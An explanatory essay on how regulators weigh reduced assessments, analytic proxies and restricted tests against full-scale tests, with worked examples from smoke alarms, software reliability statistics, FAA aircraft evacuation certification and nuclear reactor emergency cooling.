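# Reduced and Proxy Testing Versus Full-Scale Testing in the Safety Certification of High-Risk Systems

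## Certification and the substitutes for a full-scale test

Safety certification is the formal decision, by a regulator or a body it recognises, that a system is safe enough to use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration certifies drugs and medical devices. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI in a similar way, explains that a firm in either field may not sell its product until the regulator has approved the evidence for its safety. No such body yet certifies frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own documented decision to release a model.

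The most direct evidence a regulator could ask for is a full-scale test, which tests the complete system, at full size, under the conditions the safety claim covers. Often no such test exists, and the regulator accepts a substitute, meaning any evidence used in place of a full-scale test. Almost every safety claim about AI relies on substitutes.

Certifying a system means claiming that its dangerous failures will be rare enough in a stated use, and several industries put a number on "rare enough". *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collects approximate targets from the main standards. For aircraft, they range from one failure in a thousand hours for the less critical functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. For cars, they range from one in a million to one in a hundred million. Before service begins, someone has to sign off that the system will meet its target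 over years of use.

### Testing a smoke alarm

A household smoke alarm is supposed to sound early enough for people to get out. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this at full scale. *Home Smoke Alarm Project, Manufactured Home Tests* (Peacock, Averill and colleagues, 2005) reports 27 experiments in a manufactured home, and the team also ran nine in a two-storey house. The researchers placed groups of alarms in the room where the fire started, in at least one bedroom and at a central point on every level. NIST (2008) then compared when each alarm sounded with when the house stopped being survivable. The difference is the escape time.

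Householders test a smoke alarm by pressing its test button. If the horn sounds, the circuitry, horn and battery are working, according to the manual of the alarm maker Kidde, which also warns owners never to test with an open flame. The tests in UL 217, the American standard for smoke alarms, fall between pressing the button and burning a house in scale. NIST (2016) studied a version of the standard that added room-scale fires of smouldering and flaming polyurethane foam, and a test with broiling hamburgers to check for false alarms from cooking.

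### Three kinds of substitute

Reduced assessment means examining a system less extensively because it resembles one that has already been assessed. For example, a manufacturer who puts an approved alarm's circuit into a new casing might ask to skip the fire tests. The regulator then compares the new alarm with the approved one, which is called the reference product.

An analytic proxy is a calculation, simulation or indirect measure used in place of the outcome of interest. Examples include a computer model of smoke moving up a staircase, and an AI model's score on exam questions that a developer uses to judge how much the model could help somebody make a weapon.

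A restricted test is a real test that is smaller, shorter, contained or limited to parts of the system. The foam fires in a single room and the button are both examples. In practice, engineers combine the kinds of substitute. They use restricted tests to check a calculation, then use the calculation to argue that a modified product resembles the old one.

There are mostly good reasons to accept substitutes for a full-scale test. Full tests can be dangerous, as when volunteers hurry out of a darkened aircraft cabin. They can be impossible, since testers cannot produce the once-in-a-century storm that a new bridge has to survive. Sometimes the law forbids them, as it forbids laboratories to build a biological weapon to find out whether an AI model's instructions work. Some harms, such as the wear of an implant over ten years, appear too slowly. Full tests can also cost too much. Butler and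 Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, remark that computers built to keep working when a part fails are so expensive that testers can rarely afford to run more than ten at once.

### Three questions to ask of a substitute

Evaluating a substitute for a full-scale test means asking whether it measures what matters, whether its result carries over to full scale and real conditions, and whether an unsafe system would have done badly on it. A substitute can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

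*Certified Safe* retells the standard case of measuring the wrong thing. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its control laboratory cleared the liquid after checking flavour, appearance and fragrance. Those tests may have been accurate, but they could not show whether the drug was safe. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison, and nobody tested for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma had reported deaths. More than a hundred people died. In 1938 Congress responded with a law requiring firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

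Test results are easier to carry over to real conditions for some systems than for others. In mechanical engineering, a designer can test a part under more stress than it will ever meet, or leave a safety margin between the predicted result and the limit to cover error in the prediction. Both methods depend on continuity, which means, for example, that a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this property. It fails under particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so testers often have no equivalent of mechanical stress to increase. The same program can also be more reliable at one site than another because users give it different inputs. Lohn raises a related worry about machine learning. Developers usually test a model on examples held back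 from the same collection as its training data, but in use it will receive inputs from outside that collection.

When a system passes a test, people easily forget to ask whether an unsafe system would have failed it, because a pass looks the same either way. A smoke alarm with a dead sensor and a fresh battery can still beep when someone presses the test button. First Alert Store's *Home Safety Tips* says that a beep cannot prove that an expired sensor still detects smoke. Some makers' buttons do test the sensor, so on those models a dead sensor could fail the test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is safe after a pass equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance that a safe system passes and divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. If safe systems always pass, a pass raises the odds by about 11% when unsafe systems pass nine times in ten, and leaves them unchanged when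 unsafe systems always pass too.

Medicine has a practical version of this check. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### What a run of clean trials can prove

Full-scale tests have to face the same questions, and for repeated trials the chance that an unsafe system slips through is easy to calculate. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean record unlikely, and by convention statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left standing satisfies

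(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact form, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

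| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Short form, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | of no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Fifty-nine trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. A single success, such as the one evacuation trial that an airliner maker may run, rules out only very high failure rates by itself. Even if an alarm had given warning in time in all 36 of NIST's house fires, the results would still have been compatible with a failure rate of one in thirteen.

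The bound works well for modest claims. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes some permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Studying rarer harms takes far more patients. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of the painkiller methoxyflurane with 1,250 patients, the number its planners thought they could recruit in two years. Even with no liver injuries, the study could have shown only that the rate was below 2.4 per thousand.

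Some statisticians object that the bound ignores prior knowledge, though anyone who tests an aircraft already knows something about aircraft. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for stating what one already believes about the failure rate and updating that belief with the trial results. They warn that a 95% bound, adopted out of caution, can mislead when used in a later calculation. The objection is sound, but the prior belief then needs evidence of its own, and for a new system that evidence comes largely from substitutes for full-scale tests.

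### One failure in a billion hours

At the strict end of Lohn's range, one failure per billion hours, a single copy of a system that exactly met the target would run for an average of roughly 114,000 years before failing. To show with 95% confidence, from failure-free operation alone, that the rate is no worse, it would have to run three times as long. Even so, the target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and the system is only one of many on board.

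Butler and Finelli of NASA used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years when one copy is tested, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. The same kind of calculation gives the number of miles a self-driving car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety on the road.

One alternative to full-scale testing is to find bugs, fix them, and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability near 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found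 first, so those that remain cause failures rarely and take longer to find.

The other substitute for a full-scale test is redundancy. Three teams write the program separately, and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Nor can testers establish independence by experiment at the level required, since they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and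 Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by calculating how confident an observer can be in a program. If an observer with no prior opinion about the program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the observer would have to see a billion hours of failure-free operation to have even odds of a billion more.

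They also asked how far other evidence could close the gap. The evidence they examined corresponds closely to reduced assessment and analytic proxies. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all of them good enough. An observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should then estimate the probability that the next product will be good enough as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one in twelve chance of failure, and this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Software engineering has no agreed measure of that resemblance. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Combining all the evidence helps, but in their judgement not nearly enough.

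The result is narrower than people sometimes assume. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system would need only 1.3 years of testing if it receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls are nothing like that, but some emergency systems come closer. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate.

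Regulators have handled the gap in different ways. The aviation software standard DO-178 did not quantify software errors and relied on prescribed good practice, which Littlewood and Strigini criticized as "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers who needed greater reliability had to provide separate safety mechanisms. The nuclear approach seems more honest because it fits the design to what the evidence can support.

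### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the smoke alarm, the top claim would be that it wakes people in time. That claim depends on smaller claims that the sensor detects the common kinds of fire, that the horn is audible through a closed bedroom door, and that the battery outlasts its warning signal. Each needs its own evidence, some from full-scale tests and some from substitutes. The case must also state its assumptions, such as that owners replace the unit when it expires.

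Safety cases exist because the older approach, which requires developers to follow a list of prescribed practices, does not establish how safe the product is. DO-178B, for instance, demanded a very costly form of test coverage whose benefits researchers had not been able to confirm. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, still could not agree on what reliability its recommended practices deliver. A safety case requires the developer to show that the particular system meets its goal. Britain's Ministry of Defence simplified its software standards and asked contractors for a written case instead of compliance with a list.

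A written argument can still be weak, because engineers often combine test results, past experience and analysis informally, and a tidy document can hide how much depends on one unsupported step. Littlewood and Strigini describe a simple method of estimating the chance that each key assumption is false and counting the system as failing whenever one is. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its central assumption is wrong, the case supports a figure of about one in a thousand. Only better evidence for the assumption can lower that figure.

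## Aircraft evacuation: analysis in place of a dangerous trial

Before an airliner with more than 44 seats enters service in the United States, its manufacturer has to show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits shut. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces this rule under section 25.803(c) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The direct way to comply is a full-scale test, in which volunteers and crew are timed as they leave a real aircraft. The alternative is a calculation backed by smaller tests, which the FAA accepts if the data are equivalent to those from a full-scale test.

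The regulation and FAA's guidance, *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (Advisory Circular 25.803-1A, 2012), set the conditions of the trial. Only the emergency system lights the cabin. Bags, pillows and blankets lie in the aisles, and life-size dolls stand in for two-year-olds. At least 40% of the passengers are women, at least 35% are over 50, and all are in normal health. No participant knows in advance which exits will work. Timing stops when the last person has both feet on the ground. FAA treats the result as a benchmark for comparing aircraft under identical conditions, and does not claim that it predicts how long people would take to escape from a burning aircraft.

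### How analysis entered the rule

In 1965 the FAA began requiring airlines to run the trial within a two-minute limit, mainly to check that crews could carry out their evacuation procedures. In 1967 it extended the requirement to manufacturers and cut the limit to 90 seconds because inflatable slides had improved. The 1967 rule also introduced the first substitute for the trial. If a manufacturer changed the cabin layout, or changed the capacity by up to 5%, it could show by analysis alone that the aircraft still met the limit. This was a reduced assessment that used the aircraft from the earlier trial as the reference product.

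In 1978 the FAA removed the 5% limit, so manufacturers could use analysis far more widely, in principle even for a completely new aircraft. However, they had to provide more evidence each time. The FAA had first proposed accepting analysis either alone or combined with tests, but the final rule did not allow analysis alone because a new or much larger model might have too little test data to support the analysis.

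### Injuries in the trials

The 1978 change came about because volunteers kept getting hurt, according to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* (1993), part of a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology. In seven trials that manufacturers ran between 1972 and 1980, 166 of 2,571 participants were injured (6.5%), as were 212 of 3,761 (5.6%) in 12 trials between 1981 and 1991. FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (2004) gives a lower count for 1972 to 1991, with 269 injuries among 5,797 participants, also in 19 trials. Neither document explains the difference, but on either count about one participant in twenty got hurt. Where FAA had details, half the injuries were cuts or grazes, and 13 of the 216 injured people had broken a bone. AI developers also encountered hazardous tests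 in 2026.

The worst injury came on 26 October 1991 in Long Beach, California, where McDonnell Douglas wanted to raise the capacity of its MD-11 from 399 passengers to 410. The company ran two trials that day and missed the 90-second limit in both. Forty-seven people were injured, including a 60-year-old woman hired for $49, who fractured her spine going down a slide headfirst. A hospital spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that she would be paralysed and dependent on a respirator for life (*Long Beach Woman Paralyzed in Airplane Evacuation Drill*). The FAA's 2004 rule confirms the paralysis.

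Although these two trials are the strongest argument against full-scale tests, they are also one of the better reasons to keep them. The FAA interpreted the darkness requirement so strictly that the team even shielded the light from the video monitors, and the cabin crew, who came from different countries, coordinated poorly. The Office of Technology Assessment used the result to illustrate what analysis leaves out, since the models of the time estimated how fast people leave under ideal conditions. A calculation based on average flow rates would not have shown how poor crew coordination in the dark affects an evacuation.

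FAA did not ask for a third attempt of the same kind. Anthony Broderick, an FAA associate administrator, told the Los Angeles Times in *FAA Alters the Rules for MD-11 Safety Test* (1993), "It is the realism, chaos and confusion that we don't want to simulate". McDonnell Douglas first ran ten tests with 100 people each to measure how fast they passed through the doors. In December 1992 it emptied the aircraft onto platforms and gentle ramps instead of slides. The limit was cut from 90 seconds to 62, which left 28 seconds for opening doors, inflating slides and hesitating at the top. The cabin emptied in 56 seconds, and FAA accepted the result. There were four minor injuries in the whole programme.

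C. O. Miller, formerly the government's chief accident investigator, objected that people hesitate when they look down a slide but not when they step onto a platform. The FAA had allowed about 15 seconds for hesitation, but a fixed allowance does not show whether a particular slide makes people hesitate longer. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise noted that platform tests provide little information about how a new slide affects the whole evacuation, although manufacturers often change their slides.

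In 2004 the FAA also made the full-scale trial safer. Manufacturers may now inflate the slides beforehand, allow a little light outside the aircraft and brief passengers on how staff will stop the trial if something goes wrong.

### Calculating an evacuation

Boeing presented a method of analysis to FAA in 1982, and FAA's guidance now contains a formula of the same kind. It treats each exit as a queue and adds two times together. The first is preparation, which runs from the starting signal until the first person reaches the ground. It includes the attendant's reaction, opening the exit, inflating the slide, the first person's hesitation and the slide down. The second is the flow of everyone else. If n people use an exit and they reach the ground t seconds apart on average, the last one arrives after

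T = preparation + (n − 1) × t

The formula uses n − 1 because preparation already covers the first person. The aircraft is empty when the slowest exit has finished.

The following example uses rates from the certification trial of the Boeing 757-200, as given in the FAA's guidance, and only the numbers of people are invented. Suppose 220 people leave a similar aircraft through the same three doors on the left side, and the crew send 80 to each of the two forward doors and 60 to the slower one at the back.

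| Door | Preparation | Time per further person | People | Last person down | Time left before 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1L | 8.1 s | 0.847 s | 80 | 75.0 s | 15.0 s |
| 2L | 11.8 s | 0.873 s | 80 | 80.8 s | 9.2 s |
| 4L | 10.0 s | 1.154 s | 60 | 78.1 s | 11.9 s |

The aircraft is empty after 80.8 seconds and passes. If 20 of the people meant for door 1L go to door 4L instead, door 4L needs 10.0 + 79 × 1.154 = 101.2 seconds, and the aircraft fails with the same doors, slides and passengers. Because the engineer must assume how passengers divide among the exits, the FAA wants evidence for that assumption from earlier trials. An engineer may assume that passengers walk past one open exit to reach another only if passengers did so at an identical type of exit, in a full-scale trial of an aircraft with the same number of aisles.

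The FAA also requires a safety margin. The engineer subtracts each exit's time from 90 seconds, and the remainders must total at least nine seconds. In the example they total 36. Nine seconds is 10% of the limit, but the exits share it, so an aircraft with three exits in use needs an average of only three seconds at each. The exits can share the margin because a crew can move people from a slow exit to a faster one, so the margin depends on the same assumption about the crew as the rest of the calculation. Engineers may instead use slower flows and longer preparation times than the averages. This seems to offer better protection because it allows for every exit performing badly at once.

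A dispute over the Boeing 747 exposed another gap in the formula, which has no term for how far people must walk to an exit. In 1984 Boeing proposed to deactivate one of the five pairs of exits on 747s already in service and to cut the maximum number of passengers from 550 to 440. With half the exits shut, each working door would serve 110 passengers in either version, so the formula gives the same time for both, even though the doors would be more than 60 feet apart without the middle exits. An FAA office approved the change based on an analysis. Flight attendants' unions took the matter to Congress, and the FAA's administrator announced his disapproval at a hearing in 1985. In 1989 the FAA barred manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet.

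Tests of components are supposed to fill such gaps. The circular's list, which it leaves open to additions, covers:

- how fast people leave through each new combination of exit and slide
- how long it takes to open the exits and get the slides ready
- whether the attendants' training and procedures get people out quickly, possibly in a full cabin that empties onto platforms or ramps
- what altered passageways and relocated cross-aisles do to the flow
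- the effect of different emergency lighting, inside or outside
- whether attendants can still manage the evacuation from new seat positions
- communication between decks and, if necessary, movement between them

Some of these results carry over to a full evacuation more easily than others. A slide inflates in the same time whether or not anyone is waiting for it, so the FAA accepts inflation times from separate tests. How readily people jump onto the slide may depend on the lighting, so the FAA may want that tested under trial conditions.

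### Objections from crews and auditors

After the 1991 accident, the FAA asked a working group of manufacturers, airlines, unions and passenger groups to make the trial less dangerous. The group recommended full-scale trials only where approved test data could not support an analysis, and three organisations wrote letters of dissent. The Association of Flight Attendants complained that nobody had systematically examined how the injuries happened, and that without full trials the FAA would lose information on how crews perform. The Air Line Pilots Association thought the group's report was biased towards approval by analysis alone, because the group had no injury data for anything between a pure calculation and a full trial.

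Staff at Douglas, by contrast, considered their model more credible than a trial, because a trial's result depends on many human factors. This view has some merit, since one unlucky volunteer can decide a trial. But a real evacuation depends on human factors too. The claim was also hard to check, because Boeing and McDonnell Douglas supplied incomplete data when the Office of Technology Assessment tried to analyse the figures behind the models statistically.

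*FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (Transportation Department Inspector General, 2020) provides much better evidence on how the method works in practice. It covers 43 trials and 29 analyses that manufacturers completed between 1966 and 2017. Manufacturers completed 13 trials and six analyses in the 1980s, compared with two trials and nine analyses from 2010 to 2017. They used 19 of the 29 analyses to increase the number of seats.

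Much of the data was old. The FAA had certified six of the ten most common airliner models in the 2017 American fleet by analysis, four of them using data at least ten years old, and one 2018 certification relied partly on a trial from 1974. Age alone may not matter much for data on a door mechanism, but passengers change, and the average American gained more than 30 pounds between 1960 and 2016. One manufacturer used data about 12 years old, which gave an evacuation time under 90 seconds for one exit, although it could have used data about three years old, which gave a time over 90 seconds.

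The auditors also found that FAA had certified ten models using inaccurate data or calculations that left some people out. In a 1996 trial, for instance, flight attendants checked the cabin for remaining passengers before leaving, and still got out within 90 seconds. For two later models, the manufacturer reused that trial's data but dropped the attendants' exit times, which made the exits look faster. The manufacturer had said crews would not make this check in an unplanned emergency. That could justify adjusting the attendants' times, but leaving them out is harder to defend because the rule requires everyone to get out.

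FAA could not easily notice such errors because it left most of the reports with the manufacturers and had to request them when the auditors asked. It had also told a passengers' group that manufacturers ran the Boeing 737-300 and Airbus 320 trials with every row 28 inches apart, but the trial reports showed wider spacing. FAA replied that the 90-second trial is only one of many cabin safety requirements and that the auditors had overstated its importance. That is a fair point about cabin safety, but it does not excuse wrong numbers in an analysis. FAA agreed to improve how it collects and checks the data.

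### One trial and a thousand simulated ones

The FAA had accepted no computer model in place of a trial by 2012, and had still certified no aircraft with one by 2020. It later paid for a study of what such models could add, *Investigating the Expanded Use of Modelling and Simulation for Evacuation Certifications* (Galea, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025). The study used airEXODUS, which simulates each passenger separately. The simulated cabin resembled a Boeing 737 or Airbus 320, with 180 passengers, five crew, a pair of doors at each end and two pairs of small exits over the wings. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times, using a different population each time that met the certification rules on age and sex.

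In the certification set-up, one exit of each pair opens and the passengers divide almost perfectly among the open exits. The researchers then opened a different half of the exits, as often happens in accidents: both front doors and the two overwing exits on one side. They also had passengers head for the nearest exit, regardless of the crew's instructions. The run that combines both changes comes from an earlier modelling study.

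| Exits open | Passengers use | Fastest | Median | 95th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each pair | best exit | 62.9 s | 67.7 s | 71.3 s | 77.0 s |
| One of each pair | nearest exit | 74.9 s | 84.3 s | 90.1 s | 96.5 s |
| Both front, two overwing | best exit | 80.3 s | 88.6 s | 94.7 s | 102.7 s |
| Both front, two overwing | nearest exit | 111.2 s | 122.0 s | 127.7 s | 139.7 s |

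Galea and colleagues propose comparing the limit with the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of the simulated populations got out. Ship regulators already do this. This time rises by 23 seconds when both front doors open and the rear ones stay shut, because a single narrow aisle cannot bring people forward fast enough to use both doors fully. Slow walkers then leave gaps at both doors. When passengers choose the nearest exit, too many crowd the small exits over the wings.

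The table shows two weaknesses of a single trial. The first is that the result can depend on which volunteers take part. This hardly matters for this cabin in the certification set-up, where all 1,000 populations pass. With the other exits open, however, the median is 88.6 seconds and the 95th percentile is well over the limit. One trial would pass more often than not, so a single pass proves little, as the 3/n bound implies. The second weakness is that the rule fixes which exits open, which adding volunteers or trials would not change, and for this cabin it prescribes the fastest combination.

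The simulation is limited to one cabin and a handful of scenarios, and it includes no disabled passengers. Making the crew slightly less assertive added only a second or so, but the researchers had no data on how long people hesitate at such doors when the crew are not assertive at all. The assumption that every passenger ignores directions and uses the nearest exit is also extreme.

The comparison with real trials gives the model only limited support. From existing trial results, the researchers estimated that a real trial of this cabin would take 76.9 seconds. This is at the very top of the simulated range, though they find it reassuring that it falls within the range at all. The estimate is nine seconds above the simulated median, which suggests that the model may underestimate evacuation times. If so, evacuations in the other scenarios would also take longer than simulated. The differences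 between scenarios are probably more reliable than the exact times.

Galea and colleagues suggest keeping the real trial and adding simulated scenarios. The aircraft would have to pass the trial, and a weighted average of the trial time and the simulated times would also have to be below 90 seconds. The regulator would choose the weights. Averaging lets regulators phase in a model they do not yet fully trust, but it can also hide a failure. If the estimated trial time of 76.9 seconds gets half the weight and the four scenarios in the table share the other half equally, the average is 86.4 seconds and the cabin passes, even though three of the four scenarios exceed the limit. Ship regulators avoid this by requiring every scenario to pass. The researchers consider that too strict for aircraft because some of the simulated scenarios rest on weak data.

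### Real evacuations and an unfinished study

Most timed evacuations in real accidents have taken longer than 90 seconds. The Inspector General listed five accidents between 2009 and 2016 in which 101 to 170 people left each aircraft, taking from 1 minute 48 seconds to five minutes. FAA objected that these times have no bearing on the certification limit, because some evacuations take place without urgent danger and what matters is whether people get out before conditions in the cabin become deadly. The objection is right in principle. To use it, however, FAA would need to know how long real evacuations took and how long people had before conditions became deadly, and it had no systematic way of collecting those times.

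FAA (2022) reported to Congress on about 290 evacuations over ten years, which it had reviewed with a committee of airlines, manufacturers, unions and passenger groups. It judged the level of safety "very high" and found no evacuation-related deaths in the United States during the period. That record is better evidence of safety than any single trial, although it reflects fire-resistant cabins and rescue services as well as fast exits. FAA could establish much less about the factors that slow people down. It found no clear case in which carry-on bags had caused a measured delay, but many of the reports lacked such details, and for many events it had only news coverage. FAA had also tested evacuation with different seat sizes and spacings and found no harmful effect. The participants were able-bodied adults under 60, and FAA called the results "useful, but not necessarily definitive" for everyone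 else. Its 12 recommendations included better data collection and regular reviews of standards that depend on passengers' body size.

In Section 365 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, known as the EVAC Act, Congress required a study of how evacuation standards should reflect real conditions, including carry-on bags, children, older passengers and people with disabilities. The study was due by 16 May 2025. It was still unfinished a year later, according to a letter to the FAA from the EVAC Act's sponsors, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tammy Baldwin, published in *Duckworth and Baldwin Urge FAA to Review How Reduced Crew Size Impacts* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

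The senators also raised a case where the analysis may no longer match how airlines operate. FAA has allowed American, Delta and United to fly some twin-aisle aircraft without an attendant at every floor-level exit, so one attendant may have to open two doors up to 19 feet apart. This staffing meets the minimum of one attendant per 50 seats. But according to the senators, the Boeing 787 never went through a full evacuation trial, because FAA certified it by analysis of earlier twin-aisle models. In the formula, each second an attendant spends crossing to the other door adds a second to that door's preparation time. The senators asked FAA to study how the smaller crews affect evacuation.

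## Reactor emergency cooling: calculation and scaled experiments

Airliner makers could run the full-scale trial that analysis came to replace, but no one has ever run one for the worst pipe break in a nuclear power plant. Regulators have relied on substitutes from the beginning.

Most power reactors split uranium inside tens of thousands of thin metal-clad rods, and high-pressure water carries the heat away. The water keeps the cladding at about 600°F (315°C). In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the ordinary pumps can replace it. Much of it flashes into steam and rushes out through the break, a phase engineers call blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency core cooling system must cover the core with water again within about a minute. If it fails, the core can melt through the steel vessel around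 it.

A full-scale test would mean cutting the largest pipe of a working power reactor. If the emergency cooling and the containment both failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, according to a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate recounted in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Even a successful test would probably ruin an expensive plant, and it would cover only one break, whereas designers have to consider breaks of many sizes and in many locations.

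### The Semiscale experiments

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, used computer programs, known as codes, to judge emergency cooling. To check the codes, engineers at its Idaho site built Semiscale, a small apparatus with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, reports that in a series of tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure unexpectedly kept all the emergency water out of the core after certain simulated breaks.

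*Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes three tests designed to find out why. The heated part of the core was nine inches long, compared with about 12 feet in a power reactor, and ran at just over one megawatt. The engineers burst a disc to open a break with a tenth of the pipe's cross-section. About ten seconds later, a pressurised tank began to inject 2.6 cubic feet of water, enough to cover the core. In earlier tests, the nitrogen that drives water out of the tank had followed it into the vessel, and the engineers suspected that the gas was blowing the water back out. They therefore shut off the gas almost entirely in one test and completely in another. For comparison, the third test used no emergency water.

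The vessel still lost nearly all its water. For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of the emergency water out of the break. As the steam slowed, water collected at the bottom until it blocked the steam's path. Pressure then repeatedly built up and released in bursts, which apparently expelled the remaining water in the end. At most about 75 pounds of water gathered below the core, too little to reach it. Cladding temperatures were much the same with and without emergency water.

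Olson warned that nobody could validly extrapolate these results to a power reactor, because the apparatus was never meant to be a scale model. It had one cooling loop, for instance, whereas large reactors have several, and emergency water can arrive through the unbroken ones. The warning is right, but the results still count against the codes. Regulators were relying on them to predict a much larger and more complicated system, and they had failed on a simple one where their predictions could be checked by experiment.

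### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect at once and which every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria in individual licensing cases, and the AEC agreed to hold national hearings, which began in January 1972. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter from the 1970s that Princeton University put online in 2019, gives a detailed account from a viewpoint close to the critics'.

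The strongest evidence against the codes came from the AEC's own laboratories. The codes assumed that the core would keep its shape, but in experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, heated fuel rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. Swollen rods narrow the channels between them, which may stop water from getting through. Henry Kendall, a physicist in the Union, calculated from the Oak Ridge data that about 85% of the rods could contribute to blocking 70% to 100% of a channel. Oak Ridge confirmed that he was using the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy. The AEC had stopped funding the experiments in June 1971, soon after the unfavorable results began to appear.

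Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the interim criteria, testified that lowering one variable by 20% could turn an acceptable cooling system into one that might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses put a change of that size within the uncertainty of measurement. Robert Colmar of the AEC's regulatory staff called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactors to run at lower power until there was more experimental evidence. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations of complex situations when nobody had checked them in full-scale experiments. He pointed out that the country had paid for such experiments on nuclear weapons.

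When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the AEC to shut down or restrict 20 plants, it answered that the legal standard was "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty, and that none of the experts they cited supported such a drastic step. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). It reasoned that if every piece of adverse testimony forced a shutdown, the regulator could never hold a hearing on raising its standards. This is a sensible rule for a court, but it left the engineering question to the new regulations.

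### Fixed limits and deliberate pessimism

The AEC published its permanent rule in January 1974 as section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets limits on the calculated course of the accident:

- The cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C).
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, because hot steam turns the metal into brittle oxide.
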